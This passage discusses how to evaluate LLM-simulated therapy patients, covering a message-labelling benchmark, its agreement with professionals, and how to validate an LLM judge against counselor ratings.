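Hoang and colleagues' benchmark uses a model to label each of a simulated patient's messages instead of asking for an overall impression. The model labels the emotion as positive, negative or neutral, and assigns the message to one of three stages of progress or marks it as filler if it has no therapeutic content. A program then compares the pattern of labels with the pattern in human conversations. The labels matched the majority of five professionals 85 percent of the time for emotion and 80 percent for stage.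 When the professionals chose between two simulated patients at least four places apart in the benchmark's ranking of 14, their choice agreed with the ranking in 92 percent of cases. The researchers did not test closer pairs, and they warn that the benchmark cannot separate patients that perform similarly. It may well be unable to separate two prompts for the same patient.

In the proposed test, an LLM judge could therefore count how often the simulated patients follow their principles and check facts against the scenario, after two people have verified a sample of its answers, but counselors should rate authenticity. A team that still wants an LLM judge for authenticity should choose one from a different model family than the patient, as Sabour and colleagues did in the revised PatientHub study. It should also have counselors rate several hundred of the same transcripts, then compare the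 gain in the judge's ratings with the gain in the counselors' ratings. A high correlation between the ratings across all the transcripts is not enough, because a judge can tell good cases from bad ones and still favor the wrong prompt.
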